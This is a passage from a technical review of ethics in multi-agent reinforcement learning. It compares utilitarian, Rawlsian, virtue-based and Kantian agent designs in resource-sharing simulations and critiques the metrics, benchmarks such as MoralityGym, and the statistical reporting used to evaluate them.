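Here h is the predicted gain for one agent, and s is the selfishness factor. An egoist has s = 1, an altruist has s = 0, and a utilitarian has s = 0.5, which counts everyone equally. A fourth type, the original Sugarscape agent, takes whatever gives it the most resources immediately. The researchers ran each type from the same 500 starting configurations for 5,000 steps. No agent lives longer than 100 steps, so a run covers many generations.

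Utilitarian societies were more than twice as likely to survive as the others and gathered about three times as many resources. Over half of the societies of every other type died out. Most of the damage happened early, when egoists killed one another for their supplies. Altruists starved themselves or walked into an attacker's range whenever this made things slightly easier for others.

Utilitarians did worse on two measures, with less wealth per head and slightly more deaths per step relative to the population. The higher death rate is odd because they also died at a much greater age, and in a stable population longer lives mean fewer deaths per step. Kremer-Herman and colleagues suggest that some utilitarians chose to die for the good of the rest. More likely, extinct societies, which had nobody left to die, lowered the average death rate for the other types.

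The researchers then varied s in steps of 0.01. Above 0.8, where an agent counts its own gain more than four times as heavily as a neighbour's, results became unstable and societies often died out. Above 0.9, up to a fifth of the agents could die in a single step.

At the other end, a little selfishness was enough to save the altruists. Suppose an agent would lose 300 units by starving itself, and a neighbour would gain 1. If the agent gives its own welfare no weight (s = 0), the score for starving is +1, so it starves. With s = 0.01, the score is 0.01 × (−300) + 0.99 × 1 = −2.01, so it keeps eating. Mostly altruistic societies did about as well as utilitarian ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the two extremes but gives little reason to prefer exactly equal weights.

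Among mixed societies of egoists and utilitarians, more than half grew over a run only when utilitarians made up at least about 40% of the starting population. At 60%, about three quarters grew. The published averages cover the whole society, so they don't show whether the egoists were living off the utilitarians.

None of the societies was rule-based, so the study cannot show that outcome-based ethics beats rules. An obvious comparison is a society of egoists that never kill, which researchers could approximate by rerunning the egoists with Sugarscape's combat switched off. If those egoists flourished, a single rule against killing would have achieved much of what the utilitarian calculation did.

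The study supports only the behaviour claim of the four, and only for agents that followed a formula their designers had written. The agents learned nothing, so they did not derive a norm. Extending the runs to 50,000 steps barely changed the results, but this did not test transfer because the conditions stayed the same.

### Learning to help the worst-off

The berry gatherers of Woodgate and colleagues did learn. The researchers call their design RAWL·E, after Rawls, and at each step an agent goes through the following cycle:

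1. It observes its own health and berries, the distance to the nearest berry, and the well-being of every agent. Well-being is the number of days an agent could live on its health and the berries it carries.
2. Its neural network chooses whether to move, eat or throw a berry.
3. Its ethics module compares the lowest well-being in the group before and after the action.
4. The module issues a self-sanction of +0.4 if the minimum rose, −0.4 if the agent could have raised it but did not, and 0 otherwise.
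5. The agent adds the sanction to its ordinary reward and trains its network on the sum.
6. A norms module records the situation and the action as a behaviour. Behaviours score higher if the agent uses them often and earns a lot from them, and the scores fade with age.
7. Once 90% of the agents share a behaviour, it enters a common list of norms.

In the published algorithm, the network chooses the actions and the norms module only records them. Each agent therefore learns to throw from its own rewards, and norms do not spread from one agent to another. The list shows that all the agents have learned the same habit.

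A replication would need to resolve two inconsistencies. Under the general formula, the sanction penalises any fall in the minimum, but in the description of the experiment it penalises a missed chance to raise the minimum. Since every agent loses health at every step, the general formula would often punish agents just because time had passed. The printed settings also don't fit the results. An agent that starts with 5 health and loses 0.01 per step would still have 4.5 after the maximum of 50 steps, even if it ate nothing. Yet the average run ended before step 50, which happens only when all the agents have died. A replication should take the settings from the public code.

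The researchers used two layouts. In the "capabilities" layout, tall agents can reach only the berries in trees and short agents only those on the ground. In the "allotment" layout, each agent can pick berries only on its own plot, and some plots grow more than others. The baseline agents had the same kind of network but no ethics module. The averages below come from 2,000 test runs.

| Measure | Capabilities: baseline / RAWL·E | Allotment: baseline / RAWL·E |
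|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (Gini index, 0 is equal) | 0.12 / 0.07 | 0.20 / 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being | 5.81 / 7.69 | 7.18 / 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 35.25 / 37.05 | 51.50 / 59.80 |
| Length of run in steps | 38.07 / 40.5 | 47.36 / 48.19 |

The worst-off agents clearly had more to live on in RAWL·E societies. The evidence that the societies ate better is much weaker, because neither the total number of berries eaten nor the number eaten by the worst-fed agent differed significantly. The runs lasted slightly longer, but the researchers class this effect as negligible. Their text gives the baseline's total well-being in the allotments as 20.60, but the correct figure is 51.50.

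The baseline and RAWL·E agents both earned 0.5 points for every throw, and both learned to throw. Agents used the cooperative norms about 42 times on average in RAWL·E allotments and 26 times in baseline ones. The experiment therefore measures what the ethics module adds to a society that already has a reason to share. Agents earned the 0.5 points whatever the throw's effect on the receiver, so neither society learned to share from outcomes alone.

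These results support the behaviour claim. To test the persistence claim, researchers could train agents in one layout and move them to the other. The norm claim lacks evidence of enforcement, because each agent's sanction is private and no agent reacts when a neighbour refuses to share.

### How a mixture can beat its ingredients

Woodgate (2025) notes in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* that every ethical principle, maximin included, has some counter-intuitive implications. Woodgate and Ajmeri's PriENE design therefore combines four principles. The agent's ordinary reward represents egoism. The utilitarian, maximin and egalitarian principles each give a sanction that depends on whether the group improved, worsened or stayed the same by that principle's standard. The agent adds the average of these three sanctions to its reward.

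In the test world, each agent could collect berries of only one colour, and some colours were more plentiful. The researchers ran five societies for 1,000 episodes of up to 200 steps.

| Measure | Egoist | Utilitarian | Maximin | Egalitarian | PriENE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality (Gini index) | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Fewest berries | 2.06 | 1.96 | 2.09 | 3.23 | 2.81 |
| Most berries | 35.48 | 42.9 | 37.95 | 29.28 | 35.0 |
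| Total berries | 69.12 | 77.14 | 79.51 | 65.82 | 78.64 |
| Length in steps | 95.08 | 100.55 | 106.2 | 94.83 | 106.85 |

PriENE had less inequality than the egalitarian society, a higher minimum than the maximin society and a larger total than the utilitarian society. But it did not come first on all three measures, since the egalitarian society had the highest minimum and the maximin society the largest total. The puzzle is why the single-principle societies did so poorly at their own goals, when a society that aims only at the total, for example, should achieve the largest total.

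This is partly because no agent was trained to maximise the score in the table. The utilitarian sanction depends on whether total well-being rose after a step, not by how much, while the table shows the berries accumulated by the end of the run. An agent can therefore collect many small approvals without achieving the best final total.

The utilitarian signal also misses the value of sharing. Suppose three agents have well-being of 10, 6 and 2, each approval is worth 1 point, and a berry is worth 1 unit of well-being:

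| Event | New well-being | Utilitarian | Maximin | Egalitarian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The richest throws a berry to the poorest | 9, 6, 3 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +0.67 |
| The richest picks a berry | 11, 6, 2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| The poorest picks a berry | 10, 6, 3 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

A throw moves well-being from one agent to another without changing the total, so it earns no immediate reward under the utilitarian principle. But it may keep the poorest agent alive to pick more berries later. A Q-learner can in principle discover such delayed benefits, but they are harder to learn than an immediate reward.

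The published averages fit this explanation. Dividing total berries by the number of steps each society lasted gives about 0.77 berries per step for the utilitarian society, 0.75 for maximin and 0.74 for PriENE. The utilitarian society gathered fastest but ended sooner, so it finished with fewer berries.

Chance may explain the rest. Woodgate and Ajmeri call the results preliminary and give no significance tests. The gap in inequality is 0.01, and the gap in total berries is about 2%. Running the same trained agents through many episodes doesn't show whether retraining them would give the same ranking. The improvement over maximin's minimum, from 2.09 to 2.81, is larger and more interesting, but it also needs to be checked by retraining the agents.

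PriENE therefore tentatively supports the behaviour claim. It doesn't show that the mixture is morally better than its parts, because someone who cares most about the worst-off should prefer the egalitarian society.

### Virtue, praise and imitation

In *Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons*, Stenseke (2022) built agents whose character traits change with experience. A tragedy of the commons is a social dilemma over a shared resource. In the simulated BridgeWorld, 100 agents live on a central island and cross bridges to four other islands, one of which has food. An agent has a 10% chance of falling into the water on each outward crossing, and others can try to rescue it. Agents can also share food with the hungry and tell the truth or lie about where the food is.

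Each agent has three traits, courage, generosity and honesty, with values between −1 and +1. An agent attempts a rescue if its courage exceeds the strength of the current, which also varies between −1 and +1. Both agents live if the attempt succeeds and drown if it fails. Aristotle held that a virtue lies between two vices, and here courage lies between cowardice at −1 and recklessness at +1.

The arithmetic of rescue shows how far the designer built this idea into the world. With a current of strength L, a rescue fails with probability (1 + L)/2 and then costs two lives, so the expected number of deaths is

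$$2 \times \frac{1+L}{2} = 1 + L$$

Ignoring the call results in one death. Attempting a rescue therefore saves lives on average only when L is below 0, and the courage value that minimises deaths is 0, the midpoint. If all currents are equally likely, a society with courage 0 loses an average of 0.75 lives per fall, while societies of cowards and of completely reckless agents each lose 1.

Agents adjusted their traits according to what they valued. Selfish agents lost reward for rescuing or sharing. Praise-and-blame agents sought the approval of others, who praised rescuers, sharers and truth-tellers and blamed the rest. A third type combined selfish and selfless values. Some populations could also imitate: an agent copied the traits of a randomly chosen agent with the same values if that agent had been more successful by those values. Stenseke ran each version ten times for 1,000 cycles.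 The published death rate divides deaths per cycle by five, so multiplying it by five gives these figures:

| Population | Deaths per cycle | Deaths per cycle with imitation |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 12.3 | not tested |
| Selfish | 15.2 | 20.4 |
| Praise and blame | 11.1 | 11.4 |
| Selfish and selfless combined | 9.2 | 9.0 |

The combined agents did best, which supports the behaviour claim. Imitation helped them slightly but made the selfish population much worse. It spreads whatever the agents already count as success, so in the selfish population, agents copied successful selfish agents.

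The praise-and-blame population comes closest to supporting the norm claim. Its agents sanctioned one another, and by complying they lost lives rather than reward, since they attempted rescues even in dangerous currents. But Stenseke had programmed what they praised and blamed, so they learned only to comply with the norm, not to enforce it. The norm was also not very good, because these agents did only slightly better than agents that learned nothing. Among those non-learning agents, the most self-sacrificing died early and left fewer descendants.

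Stenseke considers the objection that such agents are really consequentialists, because outcomes guide their learning. Stenseke replies that an agent's character produces its actions, even if outcomes shaped that character. This describes the design fairly, but the objection is also weaker than it looks because the selfish agents lose reward for attempting a rescue whether or not they survive it, so their reward depends on the act. The consequentialism is mainly in the evaluation, which counts deaths. Stenseke acknowledges that this measure may miss equality, respect and justice.

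Each situation in the design also calls on only one virtue, so the design avoids one of the hardest parts of virtue ethics. Real situations may require an agent to choose between virtues such as honesty and kindness. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends training on several objectives at once, so that designers can see these trade-offs, which a single reward would hide.

### Rules and outcomes in the same world

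A direct comparison would put societies of outcome-based learners and societies of rule-based agents in the same resource-sharing world. No published study appears to have done this, but two from 2026 come close.

*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) presents a learner that compares actions by the reward each would bring if everyone took it. The design combines a Kantian rule, to take the action one would want everyone to take, with a judgment based on outcomes. The agent's table has an entry for "everyone takes this action", which the agent updates only on steps when all the agents happen to act alike.

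The test used a simulated fishery with five agents and a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose how much to catch, and the remaining stock then doubles, up to the lake's capacity. If everyone takes 10 tons a month, 50 remain and the lake refills, so each agent catches 120 tons in a year. If everyone asks for 50, they empty the lake in the first month and get 20 tons each.

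| Learners | 5 agents: months survived / tons each | 200 agents: months survived / tons each |
|---|---|---|
| Kant-Q, shared exploration | 12 / 120 | 12 / 120 |
| Kant-Q, independent exploration | 5.4 / 50 | 1 / 20 |
| Selfish Q-learners | 1 / 20 | 1 / 20 |
| Rewarded for the average catch, 10% random moves | 12 / 113 | 1 / 20 |
| Rewarded for the average catch, 50% random moves | 12 / 2 | 5.4 / 48 |

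The utilitarian agents here are the ones rewarded for the average catch. At their best, five of them nearly matched Kant-Q's total catch but divided the fish unequally, because their reward did not depend on who caught them.

The agents in the top row had an advantage over the others because they shared exploration. They all followed the same random sequence during training, so they always acted alike. When agents explore independently, the chance that all five try a given action that none of them currently favours is (0.5/8)⁵, or about one in a million. Kant-Q then rarely updates its table, and it did worse than the better utilitarian group.

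The comparison also lacks an important baseline of selfish learners with shared exploration. When all agents always act alike, Kant-Q updates its table at every step from the agent's own reward, as a selfish Q-learner does. Selfish learners trained this way should therefore learn the same policy and preserve the lake. The fishery result is evidence for coordinated training rather than for Kantian reasoning. The Kantian rule does make a difference in the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, where the agents explored independently and only the selfish ones learned to defect.

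*Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) contrasts rules and outcomes more clearly. Simulated agents had an assigned task and could also rescue victims, but a norm prohibited entering hazardous areas. With a penalty for entering those areas, the utilitarian agent rescued substantially more victims than an amoral one, but it also broke the norm most often and completed the fewest assigned tasks. The rule-based agent never broke the norm and completed 81.3% of its tasks, compared with 72.6% for the amoral agent. An agent that combined the two approaches rescued more victims than either and also never broke the norm.

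The perfect compliance is unsurprising because a separate mechanism enforced the norm. The rescue figures are more informative because they show that a rule need not reduce the good an agent does. But the task did not involve sharing a scarce resource, so the ranking may not carry over to a society that has to feed itself.

### Who has food, who knows it, and who cares

Results in two versions of the apple-gathering game Harvest depended strongly on where the resources were. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), every method produced high equality, so equality hardly distinguished agents with a preference for fairness from those without one. In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025), two of the four agents started near the apples and two farther away. When agents were trained to maximise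 the group's total return, the distant pair earned less, while a method that balanced the group's return with fairness gave all four similar returns.

The berry worlds favour sharing to different degrees. The ethics module made a bigger difference in the allotments than in the capabilities layout, which Woodgate and colleagues attribute to crowding in the smaller world. The allotments also leave an agent on a poor plot dependent on gifts. In BridgeWorld, Stenseke tuned the chance of falling and the value of food so that starvation and drowning would be equally important. If falls were less likely, generosity would matter more and courage less. Researchers should therefore vary the layout and the amount of food, and report where the ranking of the societies changes.

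RAWL·E agents know exactly how well off everyone is, which makes helping the worst-off much easier. Real agents would have to rely on what they could see or what others told them. If agents could exaggerate their hunger, a maximin society might reward those that lied most convincingly. Woodgate and Ajmeri plan to have agents infer others' well-being from local information. A simple first test would be to hide some of the well-being figures, delay them or add errors, and see how quickly the RAWL·E agents' advantage disappears.

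BridgeWorld agents have less information, because they respond to requests without checking whether the beggar is hungry. According to the text, selfish agents beg more, but under the printed formula, begging increases with generosity and a completely selfish agent never begs. Anyone repeating the experiment should check which version the program used.

Most of these societies also consist entirely of agents with the same ethic. A generous agent in such a society never meets one that takes its berries and gives nothing back. Kant-Q is especially vulnerable because a single agent that always behaves differently prevents the others from updating their tables. The others have no way to detect or punish it. In the mixed populations that Tennant and colleagues studied, some well-meaning agents sought out partners that exploited them.

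Woodgate gives a moral reason to study mixed societies as well. Reasonable people disagree about ethics, so building one doctrine into every agent may impose it on people who reject it. The 40% threshold in Sugarscape is a useful start, but researchers need separate results for each type of agent. If the egoists in a mixed society outlive the utilitarians and leave more descendants, the society may look healthy for many generations while the utilitarians who sustain it die out.

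## Choosing measures and reading the scores

When researchers compare outcome-based and rule-based agents, the choice of measure can determine which agents look better. According to *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023), the right choice depends on which principles the researchers want to evaluate. Behavioural and normative metrics are both incomplete.

### Cooperation rate and total payoff

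The cooperation rate is the share of moves that are cooperative. Total payoff is the sum of all the agents' rewards from the environment, not counting any moral reward. Both are easy to compute but can miss exploitation. The following example uses two invented societies that play the original Prisoner's Dilemma from Tennant and colleagues (3 each if both cooperate, 2 each if both defect, and 4 for the defector and 1 for the cooperator if only one defects).

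| Measure | One player in every pair always exploits the other | Half the pairs always cooperate, half always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | 50% | 50% |
| Average total payoff per pair | 5 | 5 |
| Average payoff of the worse-off player | 1 | 2.5 |

The societies score the same on the first two measures, and only the third shows that half the members of the first society live off the other half.

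### Equality and the worst-off

Most measures of equality come from the Gini coefficient, which compares every agent with every other. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, define equality as

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |R_i - R_j|}{2N \sum_{i} R_i}$$

where N is the number of agents and R_i is what agent i received in total. The top of the fraction adds up the gaps between all pairs, so E is 1 when everyone has the same.

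The three divisions of berries from the start of this report show how the common measures disagree:

| Measure | 14, 5 and 3 berries | 8, 6 and 6 berries | 5 berries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 22 | 20 | 15 |
| Equality (E) | 0.67 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Worst-off agent | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Total × equality | 14.7 | 18.7 | 15 |

The last row is a compromise from *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). It gives a single ranking, but someone still had to decide how heavily to weigh equality against berries.

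An equality score doesn't measure how much there is to share, so three starving agents can score a perfect 1. If one agent takes everything, the formula gives 1/N, which is 0.2 in a group of five and 0.5 in a pair. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* interprets a score of 0 as one agent taking everything, which is roughly right only for large groups. Tennant and colleagues use a two-player version that runs from 0 to 1. A split of 4 and 1 scores 0.4 with their formula and 0.7 with the first one, so equality scores from different papers may not be comparable.

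Equality scores also depend on whether payoffs are compared after each round or at the end. Two players who take turns exploiting each other end up with equal payoffs, but Tennant and colleagues score each round separately, so this pair would get 0.4 every time. Leaving out agents that died can cause a worse error. If two agents finish with 10 berries each and a third starved with none, equality is 1 among the survivors but 0.67 when the dead agent is counted.

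The worst-off agent's payoff is harder to inflate, but it describes only one agent. It also tends to fall as groups grow, because the lowest payoff among fifty agents is usually lower than the lowest among five. It is therefore suitable only for comparing groups of the same size.

### Totals that rise for bad reasons

Perolat and colleagues trained selfish agents in a game where apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. Agents could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps. Besides total reward and equality, the researchers measured sustainability, the average time at which agents collected their apples, and peace, the average number of agents still in the game.

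At first the agents wandered at random and left plenty of apples to regrow, and their total harvest was close to the highest they would ever reach. After about 900 episodes they had become so good at harvesting that they stripped the map, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as at the start. From about episode 1,500 the total and sustainability recovered, eventually slightly passing their original levels. The agents had learned to shoot one another, which left fewer of them harvesting at any time. Of the three measures, only the falling peace score reflected this, so a researcher who saw just the other two might conclude that the agents had learned restraint.

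A total can also rise because an agent fails to learn. In the Harvest game, *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation* reports runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, which made it easier for the rest to harvest sustainably and produced a very high total. The researchers followed earlier work in leaving such runs out of their main results. This is reasonable for measuring how well agents cooperate once trained. But those runs matter when testing whether a training method is safe for everyone, so a paper should at least report how many there were. Multiplying the total by equality (E) only partly corrects the problem. When one agent in five gets nothing and the others get equal shares, E is 0.8, so this outcome still scores higher than a fully equal one if its total is more than 25% higher.

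In this literature, "survival" can refer to the agents, as in the berry worlds, or to the resource they share. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), which studies language-model agents, defines survival time as how long the shared resource stays above a minimum level. A lake's fish stock can last because the fishers show restraint or because most of them have starved, so a study needs to measure the survival of both the agents and the resource.

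### Counting violations

The simplest normative metric is the number of times an agent broke a rule. *Cooperate or Collapse*, for example, measures over-usage, the percentage of actions that take more than the sustainable amount. Such metrics don't measure how serious each violation was, so taking one berry too many counts the same as emptying the lake.

Violation counts also don't show how often the agent had a chance to break the rule. Suppose one harvest agent took from a poorer neighbour in 10 of 100 encounters and another did so in 5 of 5. The second has half as many violations but broke the rule at every opportunity. Dividing violations by opportunities corrects this, but an agent can also influence how many opportunities it has. The Deontological agents that could choose their partners mostly chose defectors, against whom their rule did not apply. Papers should therefore report violations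 and opportunities separately.

### When the measure is one agent's own reward

Tennant and colleagues scored every pair of players by total payoff, equality and the payoff of the worse-off player, each added up over 10,000 rounds. They point out that total payoff is "identical to the Utilitarian reward accumulated over time" and that the equality score is likewise the Equality agent's accumulated reward. They also note that none of the three measures corresponds directly to the goals of their two rule-based agents.

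Using total payoff to decide between a Utilitarian and a rule-based agent is therefore circular. If both learn perfectly, the rule-based agent can tie at best, and it will lose whenever its rule reduces total payoff. For example, in the modified Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier, where a lone defector gets 6 points, the Utilitarian should defect against an opponent that always cooperates, while the Deontological agent should cooperate.

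| Measure, per round | Utilitarian | Deontological |
|---|---|---|
| Total payoff | 7 | 6 |
| Worse-off player's payoff | 1 | 3 |
| Equality (two-player version) | 0.29 | 1 |
| Violations of the Deontological rule | 1 | 0 |

Reporting only the first row would favor the Utilitarian, and reporting only the last would favor the Deontological agent, because each was trained on that measure. The middle rows are more informative, since neither agent was trained on them, but their results depend on the game. In the other modified game, where a lone cooperator loses a point, a Utilitarian facing a constant defector defects and both players get 2. A Kindness agent cooperates and gets −1 while the defector gets 4, so the Utilitarian does better on both the worse-off player's payoff and the total. The equality formula doesn't work here, because it gives the Kindness agent's outcome −0.67 on a scale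 that should start at 0.

A circular measure can still show that training failed, as the equality score did for the Equality agent. Total payoff also shows how much agents lose by following a rule, which even a committed deontologist may want to know.

### MoralityGym and its ranked norms

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) offers the most developed normative metric for reinforcement learners. Its 98 trolley-style environments place different numbers of humans, animals and robots on 11 layouts. In each environment, a robot on a grid has to reach a goal while trolleys run towards potential victims. The robot can pull levers, push bystanders or choose not to intervene.

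The researchers describe a moral view as a list of norms in order of priority. Each norm i gets a score M_i between 0 and 1, where 1 means full compliance. The overall score is a weighted average:

$$M = \frac{\sum_i w_i M_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_k = 1, \qquad w_{i-1} = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(1 + \sum_{j=i}^{k} w_j\right)$$

The lowest norm, number k, has a weight of 1, and the formula gives the weight of each higher norm in turn. The constant β is the smallest difference in a norm's score that the researchers consider meaningful, for example 0.01. An improvement of β on one norm counts for more than perfect compliance with every norm below it. With two norms and β = 0.01, the lower norm has a weight of 1 and the higher has a weight of (1 + 1) / 0.01 = 200.

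In one dilemma, a trolley will kill five people if the robot does nothing. The robot can divert it to a track where it kills three, or push a bystander in front of it, which kills only the bystander. One norm forbids causing harm personally, by pushing. The other is to minimise deaths, and its score is 1 minus the number of deaths divided by five. The results for the two possible orders are:

| Choice | Deaths | No-push score | Fewest-deaths score | Overall, no pushing first | Overall, fewest deaths first |
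|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Switch | 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

For example, switching gets a score of (200 × 1 + 1 × 0.4) / 201 = 0.997 if the norm against pushing comes first. Reversing the order of the norms moves pushing from last place to first, although the robot's behaviour and the number of deaths stay the same. We therefore can't interpret a "morality score" without knowing the order of the norms.

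The size of a gap is also easy to misread. When not pushing is ranked first, the scores for doing nothing and switching differ by only 0.002, which could be mistaken for a rounding error but represents two deaths. The gap also depends on β. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 would reduce the higher norm's weight to 20 and widen the gap to about 0.019. A β that is too large can even change the ranking. At β = 1 the higher norm's weight is only 2, and when fewest deaths is ranked first, switching scores 0.60 and pushing 0.53, even though switching results in two more deaths. In this dilemma β should be no more than 0.2, because a single death changes the norm's score by that amount.

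Small β values also have a drawback when agents make occasional mistakes. A robot that switches in 99 runs out of 100 and pushes someone in the other causes 2.98 deaths per run on average, and it scores 0.987 when not pushing is ranked first. A robot that always stands by while five people die scores 0.995, and it stays ahead as long as the first robot pushes someone more than about once in 500 runs. Someone who thinks that no number of lives can justify a push may accept this result, but many people who merely rank pushing as worse would not.

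The metric also does not count repeated violations. The score for a norm against pushing depends only on whether the robot pushed anyone to their death during a run, so three fatal pushes lower it no more than one does. Each norm must also have its own rank, so the metric cannot represent a dilemma between two equally strong duties, a limitation that Rosen and colleagues acknowledge.

### What the baselines reveal

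The researchers tested five kinds of agent. One acted at random. Another learned from the task reward alone, which was 100 points for reaching the goal, −100 if the robot itself came to harm, and a small penalty for each step. A third, the penalised agent, learned from the task reward minus a moral cost calculated from the ranked norms. The remaining two, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, are constrained learners, trained to earn as much task reward as possible while keeping the moral cost below a limit.

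The scores below are averages over the variants of each layout. In the first two rows, the norms are to harm as few humans as possible, then as few animals, then as few robots. In the other rows, the top norm is to avoid personal harm to humans, and the last two also include a low-ranked norm against harm to the robot itself.

| Scenario | Random | Task reward only | Penalised | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
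|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard switch | 0.297 | 0.037 | 0.935 | 0.890 | 0.024 |
| Complex switch (Switch7) | 0.051 | 0.042 | 0.786 | 0.470 | 0.042 |
| Push or switch | 0.467 | 0.413 | 0.931 | 0.704 | 0.347 |
| Push, with self-sacrifice | 0.818 | 0.071 | 0.977 | 0.792 | 0.266 |
| Push or switch, with self-sacrifice | 0.955 | 0.192 | 0.996 | 0.849 | 0.625 |

In the standard switch problem, the agent trained only on the task does much worse than the random agent. It earns nothing for saving people and loses points by taking longer, so it has no reason to go near the lever, while the random agent sometimes pulls it by chance. The random agent beats the task-only agent in 12 of the 14 combinations of norms and layouts that the researchers report. Almost any agent could therefore look ethical if a paper compared it only with the task-only agent.

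The random agent also beats PPO-Lagrangian in 13 of the 14 combinations and CPO in two, both of which involve self-sacrifice. Acting at random can score well without being a good moral policy, because where the top norm forbids an act that takes several deliberate steps, an agent that moves at random may rarely commit it. Each score therefore has to be compared with the random agent's score in the same scenario. CPO's 0.849 in the last row is a poor result because the random agent gets 0.955, while its 0.470 in Switch7 is a large improvement on the random agent's 0.051.

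Separate scores for each norm are more informative than the average. In the self-sacrifice scenarios, the task-only agent protected itself well but humans badly. CPO and the penalised agent scored almost perfectly on minimising harm to humans but often let themselves be harmed. A reader who sees only the overall score would miss this difference, which bears on the moral question of whether a robot should sacrifice itself.

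### When the winner trained on the measure

The penalised agent came first in all 14 combinations. Its training cost used the same norms and weights as the score, so the result mainly shows that an agent can learn a standard included in its reward. This wasn't guaranteed, since the two constrained learners received the same cost and did worse. But the result is no evidence that the penalised agent is more ethical by any other standard, or that it discovered the norms from outcomes.

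The MoralityGym comparison does not prove that penalties work better than constraints. Rosen and colleagues ran the penalised agent in one software library and the constrained learners in another, mostly with default settings, and settings can matter a great deal. In *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe robot control, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) changed one general setting and raised the reward of three constrained methods on a pushing task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, enough to overtake the method that had been ahead. Anyone who repeats the MoralityGym comparison should also check the step penalty, which is given as 1 point in the main text and 0.1 in the appendix.

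Other studies have milder versions of the problem. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) trains agents with a setting, α, that controls how strongly they favour fair outcomes, then scores them on the Gini index and total apples eaten. Higher values of α mostly gave more equal results, as expected. More interestingly, the fair agents in the apple-harvesting game also seemed to gather slightly more apples than agents trained without the fairness term.

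Woodgate and colleagues took a different precaution. Their Rawlsian agents could earn extra reward for helping the worst-off, so the researchers lowered those agents' other rewards to keep them from beating the baseline simply because they received more reward. The bonus is still linked to one of the study's four measures, the well-being of the worst-off agent. The improvements in inequality and total well-being are therefore better evidence than that measure that the design has wider benefits.

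### How much three training runs can support

MoralityGym's results come from three seeds. A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, so training with a new seed gives an independent run. Tomilin and colleagues tested the effect of the number of seeds by training their agents 20 times on each of eight tasks. The 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the average score in either direction with two seeds, 40% with three, and 22% with five. On two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 did, because the first few runs happened to agree. So close agreement among three runs is weak evidence that the method is reliable.

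Researchers can estimate in advance how many runs they need. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement, gives the standard formula for comparing two methods:

$$n \approx \frac{2\sigma^2 (z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here n is the number of runs per method, σ is the standard deviation of scores between runs, and Δ is the true difference the researchers want to detect. The z terms depend on the risks of a false alarm and a missed difference that they accept, and with the usual choices the squared bracket is about 7.85. (This β is unrelated to the β in MoralityGym.) If σ is 0.05, detecting a difference of 0.05 takes 16 runs per method, and a difference of 0.02 takes about 99.

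By this standard, some of the MoralityGym comparisons are much more reliable than others. The gap between 0.037 and 0.935 in the standard switch problem is so large that three seeds are probably enough. The random agent's lead over CPO in the first self-sacrifice row is only 0.026. Even if we knew the random agent's score exactly, confirming that lead would take about 30 training runs of CPO, assuming the same variation of 0.05. Each published figure averages several variants as well as three seeds, but the variants are different problems, not repeats of one problem.

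Small samples also make useless changes look helpful. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an analysis of a popular set of Atari games in which comparing averages from five runs per game produced false positives more than half the time. The analysis recommends the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarter of the runs before averaging. That makes sense for comparing game-playing programs, but in a study of ethics the worst quarter may contain the runs in which agents let their neighbours starve, so such a study should report the worst results alongside the interquartile mean.

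### Whether any score can measure ethics

Some philosophers reject the whole project. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that researchers who use trolley problems as tests misunderstand their purpose. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967 in a discussion of abortion, and it was never meant to supply correct answers for scoring. It lets people examine a principle in a setting where they have fewer fixed opinions, and comparing variants shows where moral theories and intuitions conflict.

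LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) argue that a benchmark for ethics is impossible. A benchmark compares a system's answers with correct ones, so an ethics benchmark presupposes that there are moral facts and that its designers know them. Researchers often use survey results in place of correct answers. The best-known survey, the Moral Machine Experiment, collected nearly 40 million responses about whom a self-driving car should spare. A car that matches these responses agrees with the average respondent but does not necessarily do what is right. LaCroix and Luccioni add that even if there were moral facts, no set of test cases could cover the rare and unfamiliar situations in which mistakes may do the most harm.

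These are good reasons not to call a system "ethical" because it scored well. They have less force against a conditional claim, such as "this agent complied with these norms, in this order, in these scenarios". That claim can be true whether or not there are moral facts, and MoralityGym lets users supply their own norms and order. But Rosen and colleagues also defend the orders they chose, partly by citing psychological evidence that people judge harm to humans to be worse than harm to animals or robots. The objection applies to that evidence, because it describes what people think. LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about values instead of ethics, since that prompts people to ask whose values a system follows. Evaluators can answer by clearly stating the standard behind a score.

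### A procedure for reporting

For an experiment in the invented harvest world, a fair report could follow these steps:

1. Before training, write down the moral standard, including the order of the norms and any weights, and say what result would count against the claim. For example, the designer might predict that trained agents will take from poorer neighbours in fewer than 5% of encounters, without lowering the health of the worst-off agent.
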